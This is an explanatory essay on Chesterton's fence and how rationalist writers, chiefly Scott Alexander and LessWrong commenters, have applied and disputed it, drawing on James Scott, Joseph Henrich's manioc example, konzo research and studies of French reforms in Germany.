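# Chesterton's fence in Slate Star Codex and rationalist writing on reform and AI

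## What Chesterton's fence asks of a reformer

Chesterton's fence is the rule that you should not remove something until you know why it is there. It is named after G. K. Chesterton (1874–1936), an English journalist, novelist and Catholic apologist. In *The Thing*, a 1929 book of essays, Chesterton imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and proposes to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and sends the first away to think. The second reformer will say "I may allow you to destroy it" only when the first can come back and state the fence's use.

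Chesterton allows a reformer to remove the fence once he understands it, and a person can understand a thing and still think it bad. A reformer who has learned how an institution arose may conclude that its purposes were always bad, that they have become bad since, or that the institution no longer serves them. Chesterton even holds that the people who understand a convention have the best right to break it. In his examples, Joan of Arc was justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them, and a duchess may play leapfrog if she first works out what principle or prejudice she is offending.

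Chesterton justifies the condition by arguing that fences do not grow and that sleepwalkers and escaped lunatics seldom build them, so "some person had some reason" for this one. The reformer cannot judge whether the reason was a good one until he knows what it was. If something that people like ourselves built looks meaningless to us, Chesterton thinks we have very likely missed a whole side of the question.

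### The household behind the fence

The passage opens a chapter called "The Drift from Domesticity", in which Chesterton defends the family home. He first wrote the book's essays for Catholic publications, according to the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57*. In this one, he complains that people are leaving family life piecemeal, each over some private irritation, without ever deciding whether they want the traditional order or something else.

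Chesterton then states the uses of the family, as he has told the reformer to do for the fence. Parents raise children out of affection and without pay, whereas the state would have to hire staff and would end up with one harassed person minding a hundred children. The family also spreads power widely, since there are more parents than policemen, politicians or heads of big businesses, and each parent helps run a home. And a mother whose son takes a silver thimble from her work-basket can find out whether he did it for fun or for spite, while a court has to treat all shoplifters alike. Chesterton grants that the family needs a good deal of correction. He wants people to decide deliberately whether to keep, abolish or rebuild it, and he objects to letting it decay bit by bit.

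But the family is an awkward example for his argument. The case for the fence assumes that someone built it for a reason, and the family had no builder. Chesterton calls it older than all human records, so a reformer has no founder's purpose to look up, and Chesterton lists the family's present benefits instead. He then writes that because the family is so old and so nearly universal, every attempt to alter it is tomfoolery. That is an argument from age, and nothing in the story of the fence supports it, since Chesterton never gives the fence's age.

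The Society's lecture makes a similar leap. It applies the passage to Catholics who want to reform the liturgy or doctrine, and adds that reformers who do away with parts of the Church soon need replacements, and that these are always inferior. Its example is psychotherapy replacing the confessional. This is a claim about outcomes that one contested example does not establish, and a reformer could accept the whole passage about the fence and still doubt it.

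### Three claims under one name

What people call Chesterton's fence is therefore at least three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

The most modest demand of Chesterton's fence is that a reformer look for a thing's purpose before removing it. This is because failing to see a purpose is no evidence that there is none, at least until one has looked, and nobody can weigh the removal of a thing without knowing what the removal would undo. This duty to inquire doesn't depend on respect for the past, so it covers a filing rule from last spring as fully as it covers marriage. It assumes that a mistake would be worse than the time and effort of looking, so it weakens when the thing is trivial and easy to put back, or in an emergency.

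A stronger claim is that there should be a presumption in favour of what has lasted. The argument is that people tend to abandon practices that hurt them, or else do worse than neighbours who abandon them, so a practice that has survived for a long time has passed a kind of test that a new proposal has not. On this view, the burden of proof stays on the reformer even after the research is done. How good the test was depends on the case. A custom that people kept even though it harmed them and they had the power to drop it has passed a harder test than one that enriched the powerful at other people's expense.

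In *Orthodoxy* (1908), Chesterton describes tradition as a democracy of the dead, in which our ancestors keep their vote. *G.K. Chesterton*, from Miller's Book Review, treats this as the deeper foundation of the fence, but it looks more like a separate argument. Our ancestors can be outvoted, but their votes count whether or not they explain them, whereas the intelligent reformer at the fence wants an explanation and doesn't count votes.

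The remaining claim is a warning that a practice may have a use nobody can state. Its premises are that a practice can work even though the people who follow it do not know why, and that a reformer who then checks the records and asks the old men of the village will find either no reason or a false one. One source of such cases is what James Scott calls metis, practical knowledge that people learn by doing and can hardly write down. The general condition, in which users cannot tell which steps of a practice matter, is called causal opacity.

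In an invented case, a village leaves one field unploughed every third year, and a reformer who wants to plough it spends a month in the parish archive. She finds that a landlord made the rule to spite a neighbour, and that both men died two centuries ago. She has met her duty to inquire, so she can plough. Someone who presumes in favour of what has lasted will point out that forty landlords since then could have dropped the rule but did not. Someone who worries about hidden uses will add that the rule may have been resting the soil, a benefit no archive would mention.

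If the archive holds nothing at all, Chesterton's wording gives an odd result. Taken literally, a reformer who never finds the use never gets permission, and the fence stands for ever. He does not seem to have considered the case, presumably because he took it that some person's reason is always there to find. Under the duty to inquire a failed search counts for something, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the custom has a use worth keeping, and *d* the chance that the search would turn up such a use if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a use exists is

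*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is one half and the search would catch nine uses in ten, finding nothing still leaves about a 9% chance that a use exists. If the search would catch only two in ten, the chance is 44%. The presumption in favor of what has lasted amounts to a claim that *p* is high for old things, and at *p* = 0.9 even the good search leaves a 47% chance. The warning about hidden uses amounts to a claim that *d* is low. If both claims hold, with *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, the chance is 88%, so finding nothing settles the question only for someone who accepts neither claim.

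### An argument on LessWrong, December 2013

The rationalists, who have done most to turn the phrase into a habit, discussed all of this in a compressed and rather tangled form. They are the writers and readers of LessWrong and some neighbouring blogs, and have no particular connection with the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. In *Rat Traps*, a critical essay on rationalist writing, Han counts Scott Alexander among the forum's top writers who left to start their own blogs.

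Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and wrote there about medicine, science, philosophy and politics until he took it down in June 2020. Its posts are online again. Since January 2021 he has written at its successor, Astral Codex Ten, which also runs review contests for readers.

LessWrong defines Chesterton's fence as the principle that reformers should not change the existing state of affairs until they understand the reasoning behind it, and it lists epistemic modesty as a related idea. This definition sets a duty to inquire but does not mention age. In a December 2013 open thread, however, one commenter observed that much of what today's conservatives call traditional is only a few decades or a century old, and concluded that the fence does not apply to it. When asked why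 not, the commenter answered that older customs have the stronger claim, and mentioned writing an essay to explain why.

Another commenter expected the reverse, because Chesterton's fence is about knowing a thing's purpose and the consequences of changing it, and both are harder to know for old customs. This commenter allowed that it may count for something that nobody in several centuries cared enough to change a custom, but said that an appeal to the wisdom of ancestors is not Chesterton's fence. The defender of old customs objected that this reversed the argument, since we should keep a thing precisely because we don't know the reason for it.

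Each of them had a point. If the rule applies when people don't know why something exists, it will apply more often to old customs, because their reasons are harder to recover. But age then matters only through ignorance, and a ten-year-old regulation whose drafters left no notes has just as strong a claim. The objection is the better reading of Chesterton. A further reply in the thread supported it by arguing that people who are wrong about how old their tradition is are ignorant of its origin, so the rule applies to them in full.

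The thread also discussed whether you must rebuild the fence if a storm knocks it down. One participant thought not, reading the rule as advice to do nothing unless you know what you are doing. Someone replied that no institution lasts without upkeep, so the fairer question is whether you should stop the storm if you easily can. Nobody settled this, but the example shows how the claims differ. A duty to inquire before removing things gives no reason to rebuild, but a presumption in favor of what has lasted does, because if survival is a sign of usefulness, the village loses something useful whether a storm or a reformer removes the fence.

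Someone then offered a probabilistic argument against keeping unexplained customs. While a practice still serves its purpose, people have a motive to pass that purpose on, because it helps them teach the practice. Once the purpose has lapsed, remembering it only gives people a reason to stop. A custom that survives without its reason is therefore more likely than most to be obsolete. In the terms above, this is a claim that *d* is high. Someone replied that the explanations that stick to a practice are the catchiest and seldom true, and that a practice may last longest with no explanation at all, which makes *d* low. The only example in the exchange was the economist Robin Hanson's claim that school is not really about learning. Both mechanisms are plausible, and which one dominates probably differs between a building code with committee minutes and a rule about how to cook a root.

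### A phrase people yell

Despite such disputes, the phrase caught on. The *Chesterton's Fence* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists fourteen posts from August 2012 to May 2024. One is Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post, which argues that removing fences is itself an established habit with a good record, and so could be called a meta-fence. The seven posts that name the fence in their titles received between 1 and 35 points, while the three most popular posts, none of which name it in their titles, received 249 to 301. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that rationalists use the phrase in passing more than they examine it. Miller's Book Review collects examples from outside rationalist writing, including the economist Russ Roberts on choosing whom to marry and Timothy Carney of the American Enterprise Institute on Elon Musk's plans for Twitter.

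Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a contest entry by a reader who stayed anonymous during the voting, reviews *The Educated Mind*, a 1997 book by the educational theorist Kieran Egan. Egan distinguishes "Philosophic" understanding, in which people build general schemes, from "Ironic" understanding, in which they doubt that any scheme will ever be enough. The reviewer considers rationalists mostly Philosophic but slightly Ironic, and cites as evidence their "penchant for yelling" "Chesterton's fence" whenever anyone criticises something they don't understand. The reviewer means this as praise. In the reviewer's account, the phrase is shorthand for expecting the world to be more complicated than our models of it, and for suspecting, when something looks stupid, that we may be the ones being stupid.

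That keeps Chesterton's humility but loses the rest of the story, in which the reformer must find out what the fence is for and may then get permission to remove it. Someone who yells the phrase at a critic doesn't say whether the critic should look for the custom's purpose, defer to its age, or give up hope of ever finding the reason for it. Han complains that members of the rationalist community made useful terms lifeless by parroting them. The fence is not among Han's examples, but it runs the same risk. It was still in use in July 2025, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) carried a guest review of school with Chesterton's passage as an epigraph.

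Alexander has used the phrase more carefully than that. *Chesterton's Fence*, an index page to the Astral Codex Ten archive, includes a passage of his on people who cultivate several personalities. He considers Julian Jaynes's hypothesis that ancient people related to their gods much as patients with dissociative identity disorder relate to their other selves. Alexander reasons that if Jaynes was right, the chief commandment of Judaism, his ancestral religion, was an order to stop doing this. He is not a religious Jew and does not claim to have shown that Jaynes was right. But he has a guess about the fence's purpose and an old prohibition that fits it, and for those reasons he says he is "at least willing to listen".

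## Scott Alexander on practical knowledge and unexplained customs

Alexander set out his view of old practices mainly in two book reviews. The earlier one, *Book Review: Seeing Like A State* (16 March 2017), covers a 1998 book by James Scott, a Yale anthropologist and political scientist, on why large government schemes to improve people's lives have so often failed. Alexander jokes that Chesterton would have written Scott's book had he been an economic historian. He never uses the phrase "Chesterton's fence", but most of the cases he retells are about planners who removed something before they knew what it did.

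In eighteenth-century Prussia, foresters cut down mixed woodland and planted evenly spaced rows of Norway spruce, which gave the most timber. Nearby villages lost their game and medicinal herbs. Disease and fire spread easily among the identical trees, the soil stopped renewing itself, and after a generation the spruces grew stunted. Foresters elsewhere in Europe copied the method anyway.

James Scott's explanation is that states want legibility, his word for how easily a central authority can count, tax and control a society. An official can value a spruce plantation from a map, but he would need a local guide to value an old forest. States standardised measures for the same reason. A pint was 0.93 litres in eighteenth-century Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil, so a king who taxed grain by the pint could hardly know what his subjects owed him. States also imposed surnames to make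 people easier to track. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines had officials assign surnames from an alphabetical list, and the residents of whole towns ended up with surnames that began with the same letter.

James Scott calls the planners' ideology high modernism, the confidence that experts can redesign society from general principles without drawing on what its residents know. Scott's main example is the architect Le Corbusier, who offered to demolish Moscow and rebuild it along rational lines. When the Soviets declined, he changed the name on the plan to Paris. His followers built Brasília for 500,000 people. Twenty years later it was half full, while almost a million people lived in the suburbs that had grown up around it.

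Farmers in Tanzania had the kind of practical know-how that such planners missed, which James Scott calls metis. They grew dozens of crops together in the same field, and colonial experts, who had learned that a field should hold one crop, pressed them to stop. But the tall plants shaded and sheltered the short ones and broke the rain into a fine spray, which did less damage to the soil. Something was always growing, so roots held the earth in place. Crops that ripened at different times spread out the work and the risk of hunger. The experts bred varieties that did well in a laboratory or on one fenced experimental farm but failed elsewhere.

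James Scott does not object to legibility or modern methods in themselves. In his view, a catastrophe like Soviet collective farming requires four things together: a government with reasons to want a more legible population and territory, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state to impose it, and a civil society too weak to resist. His other main example is Tanzania after independence. The economist Bradford DeLong writes in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) that Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. Many of them got poor soil or lived too far from their fields to guard the crops, and the crowding encouraged cholera.

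### How much is left of the case

Alexander enjoys telling these stories but wonders what they prove. James Scott himself admits that people in the old, unplanned cities had no sewers, died of cholera and could expect to live only into their forties. He also admits that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and modern farming methods in the twentieth century, saved millions of lives. Even modern timber plantations seem to do well. Given these admissions, Alexander finds it hard to say what remains of Scott's argument.

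The economist Paul Seabright had made the same complaint more harshly in his review of the book for the London Review of Books. He calls James Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The question is fair, since by DeLong's account the forests made their owners rich for about a century. Alexander's "generation" is therefore a generation of trees, and an owner who knew how the forest would fare might still have planted the spruce.

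Seabright thinks James Scott's book conflates two claims. He finds it compelling that certain planners failed because they mistook neatness for effectiveness, but he thinks the evidence is poor that every plan that simplifies and generalises is bound to fail. James Scott treats Soviet collectivisation and scientific agriculture as failures of one kind, although collectivisation starved millions and scientific agriculture has fed far more. Seabright adds that cutting umbilical cords with dirty, rusting sickles is acceptable in the folk wisdom of many poor countries, and that infant mortality fell almost entirely because modern hygiene and public health displaced such customs.

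Alexander has a similar worry about vaccines. He writes that if he did not already believe in the value of metis, he would have no way to choose between the story of wise Tanzanian farmers who know more than their colonisers and the story of people who refuse vaccines for fear that they cause autism. He suggests that the speed of change may be what matters, because Western farmers could add one improvement at a time and see how it worked, while Tanzanians got the whole system at once. But he then brings up the Meiji Restoration, in which Japan's rulers changed nearly everything at once from 1868 onwards, with great success.

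In his best objection, Alexander suspects "a sleight of hand" in how quickly James Scott moves from the claim that each farmer eventually learns to farm well to the claim that social norms converge on good values. A farmer who plants too early sees the crop fail and can plant later the next year, but nobody gets such clear results from a marriage rule. James Scott seems to rely on competition among many people to produce good arrangements. Alexander fears that such competition can also ruin everyone, and he has seen no careful study of when it leads to each outcome.

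DeLong points out that James Scott's main argument is Friedrich Hayek's, though James Scott barely acknowledges it. Hayek, an Austrian economist, held that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among the people on the spot. That is a good reason to let farmers decide what to plant, but it gives little support to a norm that nobody chose and nobody is in a position to judge. DeLong also notes that some metis is no loss. James Scott concedes this about darning stockings, and about making fire with flint once matches were cheap.

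Alexander adds two cases of his own. As a psychiatrist, he has seen doctors refuse to keep prescribing vital drugs until a patient gives up marijuana, and the patient then fall apart because the marijuana was "load-bearing". His other case is check-cashing shops, which cash poor customers' checks for a fee. Some social scientists want to regulate these shops out of existence because they charge more than banks. Alexander thinks the shops often give poor people a better deal, for complicated reasons that comparing prices does not reveal.

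In both cases somebody knows what the thing is for. Alexander says his patients are usually happy to explain their odd reactions to anyone who asks, and that the doctors in his story had heard the explanation many times but hadn't believed it. Chesterton's duty to inquire works well for this kind of ignorance if the reformer listens to the answer. It works much less well when nobody knows the answer, and Alexander ended the review wishing that James Scott had written more about cultural evolution as something separate from what individuals know.

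### A root full of cyanide

Two years later, Alexander reviewed a book on this subject by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. *Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success*, from 4 June 2019, describes Henrich's argument that humans owe their success more to accumulated culture than to raw intelligence. Clever, well-equipped European explorers, for example, starved in places where the local people lived comfortably. Alexander groups the book with James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* and Chesterton's works as attempts to justify tradition. He thinks Henrich improves on both, because Chesterton only vaguely understood that he was writing about cultural evolution and Scott understood it only slightly better.

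In cultural evolution, practices spread because the people or groups who follow them do better or attract more imitators. Imitators often copy everything a successful person does, since they cannot tell whether a great hunter owes his success to his bow or his prayers. Practices also spread through competition between groups. In *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "The Secret Of Our Success"* (2019), Alexander quotes Henrich on the New Guinea highlands, where groups that raise more pigs can form more alliances, obtain more wives and grow faster than their neighbours. A practice can spread in either way without anyone understanding why it works.

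Henrich's most famous example is manioc, also called cassava, a starchy root from South America. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, which separates the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking and eating them. The work takes the women about a quarter of their day.

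Henrich then imagines a Tukanoan mother who wonders whether all the steps are necessary. She concludes that they are meant to remove the bitter taste, and she tries leaving some out. She finds that boiling removes the bitterness and nobody has diarrhoea or vomits. She now has several more hours a day for her children. But boiling leaves enough cyanide to cause chronic poisoning, and years or decades later her family begins to develop swollen necks or nerve damage. By then nobody has much reason to blame the change of recipe. Henrich calls this causal opacity.

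He uses Africa as the real-life test. Early in the seventeenth century, the Portuguese brought manioc to West Africa but not the methods for processing it. The plant spread quickly because it is easy to grow and yields well in poor soil and drought. Some African groups developed effective processing methods of their own, but these have spread slowly. Centuries later, chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa.

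The Tukanoan mother is a problem for Chesterton because she would pass his test. She has asked what the custom is for and found a real use, so his intelligent reformer would have to let her change it. Finding a true but minor purpose tends to end the search, whereas finding none at least leaves the searcher a little uneasy. Asking her elders would not help if all they can say is that people have always done it this way.

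Elders can also give a plainly false reason for a custom. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid eating shark, which contains chemicals that can cause birth defects. When anthropologists pressed them for a reason, they said that eating it would give their babies shark skin. A sceptical young Fijian could easily refute that, eat shark and harm her child. Alexander concludes from such cases that for nearly all of history "using reason would get you killed".

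### Hours against cyanide

In *Reason isn't magic*, the rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman objects that nobody has shown the African shortcut to be a mistake. He asks whether anyone has weighed the hours people saved against the harm the cyanide did, and how many people would have starved without a crop that grew where others failed. Many of us make a similar trade when we eat convenience food that we know will probably shorten our lives. He also thinks the comparison is unfair, because it sets perhaps a day's thought by people who were just trying to get by against many generations of trial and error, and because Henrich picked the example for how hard the harm is to notice.

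The point about famine is weaker than it looks, because although manioc surely kept people alive, they could also have processed it properly. The point about hours is better. If a quarter of the day means four waking hours, a Tukanoan woman spends about 1,460 hours a year detoxifying manioc, and a family could do a great deal with that time.

This protects her from diseases such as konzo, a sudden and irreversible paralysis of the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, link it to badly processed bitter manioc in a diet with too little protein. They count 6,788 published cases up to 2009, though unofficial reports suggested at least 100,000 by 2000. Even the higher figure is small compared with the 500 million or more people who live on manioc, but the disease is confined to a few parts of Africa. There, according to *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by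 Spastic Paraparesis* (2021), it usually affects 1 to 5% of people and at times as many as 20%.

Diet strongly affects who gets konzo. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (2015) describes outbreaks in Mozambique, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo in which people of the same ethnic group living only five kilometres away had almost no konzo, and these people ate fish from the sea or a lake, or meat from the forest. Henrich's account puts too much weight on processing. The shortcut may have been reasonable for people who had plenty of protein, but terrible for those who didn't.

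However, Hoffman's comparison with convenience food assumes that people know roughly what they are giving up, whereas the mother in Henrich's example thinks she is saving hours without giving up anything. Some of the harm is also so hard to see that villagers could not have weighed it against the time saved. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide in Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2024) reports impaired thinking even among children in konzo areas who do not have konzo.

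One of Hoffman's readers objected that badly prepared manioc makes people dizzy and sick within hours, so they don't need twenty years to learn that it is poisonous. The reader also argued that Amazonian farmers bred the plant for thousands of years, which suggests that they knew what they were selecting for. Finally, the Tukanoans may have evolved a greater tolerance for cyanide, in which case their cooking would explain less of their good health.

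The first objection is true of acute poisoning, but Henrich argues that boiling prevents the acute symptoms and leaves the risk of chronic poisoning. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* (2019) supports him, finding that boiling whole roots or pieces usually leaves half or more of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the plant enzymes that would otherwise break down the poisonous compounds. Grating the root and letting it stand gives those enzymes time to work. Boiling also makes the danger harder to taste, since it reduces the bitterness that *Bitter taste receptors* (2021) describes as an important gauge of whether food is safe.

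Alexander gets the timing wrong, at least for konzo. He writes that people who took the shortcut would sicken and die twenty years later, but konzo comes on within a week and then gets no worse. A sudden paralysis ought to be easier to trace to its cause than a slow decline, but its victims may have eaten the same food for years without harm until drought or war took away the rest of their diet.

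*Millipedes as Food for Humans* (2014), a paper that discusses cyanide in traditional foods, notes that Amazonians favour bitter manioc because it resists insects and rodents, and that they prepare it to remove the poison. People who choose the root for that reason presumably know it is dangerous. They therefore probably understood the custom better than Henrich suggests, though a cook can know that a root is poisonous without knowing which steps she could safely skip. The idea of an evolved tolerance is a guess, as the reader who suggested it admitted.

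In *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019), Alexander quotes a commenter whose colleague came from central east Africa. According to the commenter, everyone there knows that manioc can make you ill, so they plant it where children and goats will not eat it and rely on it mainly when better crops fail. This is sensible in most years, but it means that people eat the most manioc during droughts, when the plant makes far more of its poison.

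In *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues (2015) report that they taught women in three Mozambican villages to wet their manioc flour in a way that removes the poison, and that the villagers' cyanide intake fell. This supports Hoffman's faith in reasoning, although the researchers already knew what the poison was and could measure it.

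### What Alexander conceded

Alexander's advice was milder than his slogan about reason. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), posted two days after the Henrich review, he suggests that on some questions, more study leads people further from the truth until they have studied a great deal. His main example is Britain around 1900, where he says the best-informed people leaned towards socialism while much of the public resisted it for reasons like king and country. He thinks the public was right, but cannot say whether this was luck or because cultural evolution had given them those reasons.

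The first lesson Alexander lists, "the original Chesterton's Fence", would not have saved the Tukanoan mother, because she did try to understand the custom. Another lesson, to test a change in a small area first, might have helped her people more, because when the illness came they could have compared themselves with families who still used the long procedure. Alexander also says that people should still try to improve traditions that seem obsolete, and that a custom's survival is not evidence that it is ethical, since cultural evolution favours whatever spreads. For example, many cultures may have started eating meat because it is nourishing, but that has no bearing on whether animals have rights.

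Alexander made a larger concession to a commenter who had pointed out that questioning traditions is itself a tradition, about five hundred years old, and that people using it have reached the moon. This argument resembles Armstrong's meta-fence. Alexander insisted that he was not giving up on rationality, which for him means reasoning correctly. That can include giving tradition the weight it deserves, though he did not claim to know how much that is.

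The comments Alexander published on 11 June raised some doubts about Henrich's book. One reader objected that the Inuit ate their seal meat raw, whereas Henrich makes cooking it a necessary step. Another found that they cooked some of it, and Alexander excused Henrich's account as the kind of simplification he had sometimes been guilty of himself. Alexander linked to papers on the disputed claim that Aboriginal Tasmanians had lost the use of fire. He also asked the mother of a two-year-old about Henrich's claim that infants are wary of unfamiliar plants. She said her son had put them in his mouth from an early age, which Alexander called suspicious. None of this concerns manioc, but Henrich's case rests on many such stories, and a reader who cannot check them all has some reason to trust the rest a little less.

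Another commenter described an experiment that supports him. Successive "generations" of volunteers worked on a simple physical system, and their designs improved. Students of physics and engineering did no better than the others. Letting people pass on a written theory of what worked did not help, and sometimes made things worse, because it narrowed what their successors tried. So a technique can improve without anyone understanding it, at least where people can see their results, but Tukanoan cooks had to wait years to see some of theirs.

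The commenter Decius Brutus asked how many customs are like manioc processing. Perhaps people invent wasteful rituals at random and occasionally hit on one that removes poison. Groups without that ritual die out, and harmless rituals, such as painting doors with blood, survive alongside it. If so, a few spectacular cases are weak evidence about the next unexplained custom, and Decius Brutus doubted that anyone five hundred years from now would discover a hidden benefit in the waste of American colleges. Alexander replied that he seriously worries there might be one. He said that colleges somehow direct billions of dollars into basic science, and that an oil company cannot easily take over climatology. He does not know whether this depends on academic careers being too perverse and illegible for anyone to game, or whether it would survive a reform that looked reasonable.

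## LessWrong arguments over institutions and technology

If a sensible reform of the colleges might still break something nobody can see, it is hard to say when any reform could go ahead. Stuart Armstrong's meta-fence argument, posted on LessWrong in January 2016, uses Chesterton's rule to defend reform. He argued that market democracies have an established practice of pulling down old customs, with "a decent track record", so by Chesterton's rule we should not stop doing this unless we fully understand the practice.

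Armstrong's argument reads like a joke, but he is disputing a premise that people who use the phrase "Chesterton's fence" seldom defend, namely that removing things without understanding them is dangerous. One reader replied that people put effort into building fences, whereas nobody had ever put effort into building a machine for demolishing them. Another disagreed, and thought Enlightenment thinkers had designed democracy and free markets partly to make guilds and aristocracies easy to dismantle. A neater objection is that even if society does remove fences at the best possible rate, a small step in either direction from an optimum makes almost no difference, so a reformer who spends an extra week checking does almost no harm.

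Several readers asked how Armstrong had measured the track record. He said he had done it very informally, by thinking of all the times when people objected to a change on roughly these grounds and the change turned out fine. His examples were clean air laws, minimum standards for child workers, wider voting rights and above all the NHS, Britain's public health service. People had wrongly predicted that the NHS would reduce overall medical costs, and most other forecasts, hopeful or gloomy, were also wrong. Armstrong concluded that nobody had really known what would happen, but the NHS basically worked.

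But these reforms were not made blindly. One reader pointed out that opponents of each explained at length why the old arrangement should stay, and supporters why it should go. Britain extended the vote in steps from 1832 to 1928, when women gained it on equal terms with men. Another reader said that Chesterton's rule is about acting in ignorance and has nothing to do with precedent. Armstrong admitted that his definition might have expanded until it was almost the same as Burkean conservatism, a general distrust of changing traditional things for promised benefits. It is named after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who wrote against the French Revolution.

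After that admission, he can no longer use his examples as evidence against the duty to inquire, though they still count against a presumption in favour of what has lasted. The failed forecasts also deserve more attention than they got in the thread. If years of argument left people wrong about what the NHS would cost, a reformer can inquire diligently and still fail to foresee much of what a reform will do.

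Another reader compared Armstrong to someone who laughs at the warnings about the Y2K bug, which made old software mishandle dates after 1999. Little went wrong because the warnings had made people fix the software. Armstrong compared reform instead to the pricing of sulphur dioxide emissions, where people and markets adapted after the change. His comparison may fit some reforms better, but where reforms went well because warnings led people to prevent problems, those who invoked Chesterton's fence deserve part of the credit.

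The record may also look better than it is because the harm from a change can appear long after it. *Load Bearing Walls*, a post on GreaterWrong, notes that a roof may collapse years after the walls are removed, when it is too late to replace them. Its example is Rome, where Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon nearly a century after the Punic Wars ended.

Armstrong's more modest claim is easier to defend. He said that useful fences tend to have more defenders than useless ones, so the fences that are easy to remove are mostly ones we can do without. Harmful fences have defenders too, though, particularly when someone profits from them. Armstrong allowed that his claim might not cover major institutions that nobody has yet touched, and he did not think we had comparable experience of programming an AI's goals. He also thought Chesterton's argument was stronger in traditional cultures, after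 a reader mentioned the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on customs for sharing common resources, which often look nonsensical but work.

### French armies and German guilds

Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post *The Consequences Of Radical Reform* discusses something closer to a test, a study of places where French armies abolished the old institutions after 1792. He asks readers to predict the result before reading on. When he tried this himself, he noticed he had no confidence that imposed reforms always make things worse "outside some book of cherry-picked examples".

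Alexander read the 2009 working paper, which drew on evidence from across Europe. The published version, *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011), concentrates on 19 German states and provinces. France ruled some for 19 years, some for three or six, and some not at all. Where it ruled, it abolished guilds and the remains of feudalism and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. France chose its conquests for defence and ideology, and the economists argue that it could not have identified places with good industrial prospects. They therefore treat the occupation as close to an experiment, and measure prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

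Acemoglu and colleagues mainly compare the 13 territories west of the Elbe. In 1800, 11.8% of people in the French-occupied territories lived in towns, compared with 8.5% in the others. By 1900, the shares were 43.6% and 35.6%. The researchers estimate that 19 years of French rule had added nothing to the share living in towns by 1850, but about 12 percentage points by 1900. They think the reforms helped only when industry arrived.

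This estimate is uncertain. The effect for 1900 is not statistically significant by itself. A joint test of the three dates after the occupation gives a p-value of 0.053 if larger territories get more weight and 0.46 if all territories get equal weight. Acemoglu and colleagues say they found no negative effects, but the positive ones are significant only in some versions of the analysis.

Alexander had his own doubts about the study. France invaded its neighbours, which lie near Europe's economic core, so perhaps the core did better once industry came. The Industrial Revolution started in Britain, which Napoleon never conquered and whose institutions had very deep roots. And the reforms were "kind of obviously good", so the study might show only that free markets work better than guilds. Still, he thought it fair to count the study against James Scott, from whose book he had learned that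 things that seem obviously true sometimes aren't.

The estimated benefit grows when the economists allow for distance from Paris, which partly answers the worry about location. Historians of Germany have raised harder problems. Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that 31 of the 57 reform dates they checked are wrong. By the original count, the reforms had been in force by 1850 for an average of 32 years in the occupied territories and 16 in the unoccupied west. With corrected dates, the averages are 33 and 28.5. If the corrections are right, the two groups hardly differed in how long they had had the reforms, whose effect the study set out to measure. Kopsidis and Bromley also calculate that only about 5% of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, and they attribute the later growth to coal. Acemoglu and colleagues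 had tried leaving out the coal-rich Ruhr, which changed the estimate little, but coal production also took off in several other regions.

Lecce and Ogliari (2019), in *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity*, found in data on Prussian counties that French reforms did better where the population was closer to France in religion. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, reanalysed their data and disputes this. Western Prussia was ahead of the east before the French arrived. Of 16 industrial regions on Prussian soil around 1800, 14 were in the Rhineland and Westphalia, nearly all of which France later reformed. After allowing for such earlier differences, Edwards finds no benefit from French rule and no effect of religion.

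The evidence for a benefit is weak, but nobody has shown lasting economic harm either. That is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Hayek did, that institutions have to evolve and cannot be designed, but not for Chesterton's intelligent reformer. The French knew what guilds and noble privileges did for guild masters and nobles, and they abolished them for that reason.

A defender of James Scott could say much the same, since Scott sided with peasants against the people who lived off them. Alexander replies that if Scott's lesson is only about peasants and their exploiters, it no longer applies to most modern politics, where there are no peasants and the state is partly selfish and partly altruistic. He concludes that good reforms are good and bad ones bad, which he admits sounds obvious, but he now gives less weight than he once did to whether a reform disturbs "a carefully evolved system of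 traditions".

### The stud in the bathroom

A reformer can also know exactly why something was put there and still do damage by removing it. In *Accidentally Load Bearing* (2023), the programmer Jeff Kaufman describes finding a vertical stud in his way while rebuilding a bathroom. He could easily see that it was part of the partition for a closet he no longer needed, so Chesterton's rule, as people usually put it, would have let him remove it. But badly planned changes to the house had shifted weight onto the stud over the years, and it was now helping to hold up the second floor.

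Something is accidentally load-bearing when it now serves a purpose its builder never intended. Armstrong had made a similar point when he told a critic that knowing why someone built a fence is different from knowing why it was allowed to stand. The steps in preparing manioc removed poison all along, though the cooks didn't know how, whereas the stud gained its second function only later, so no record of its origin could have included that function.

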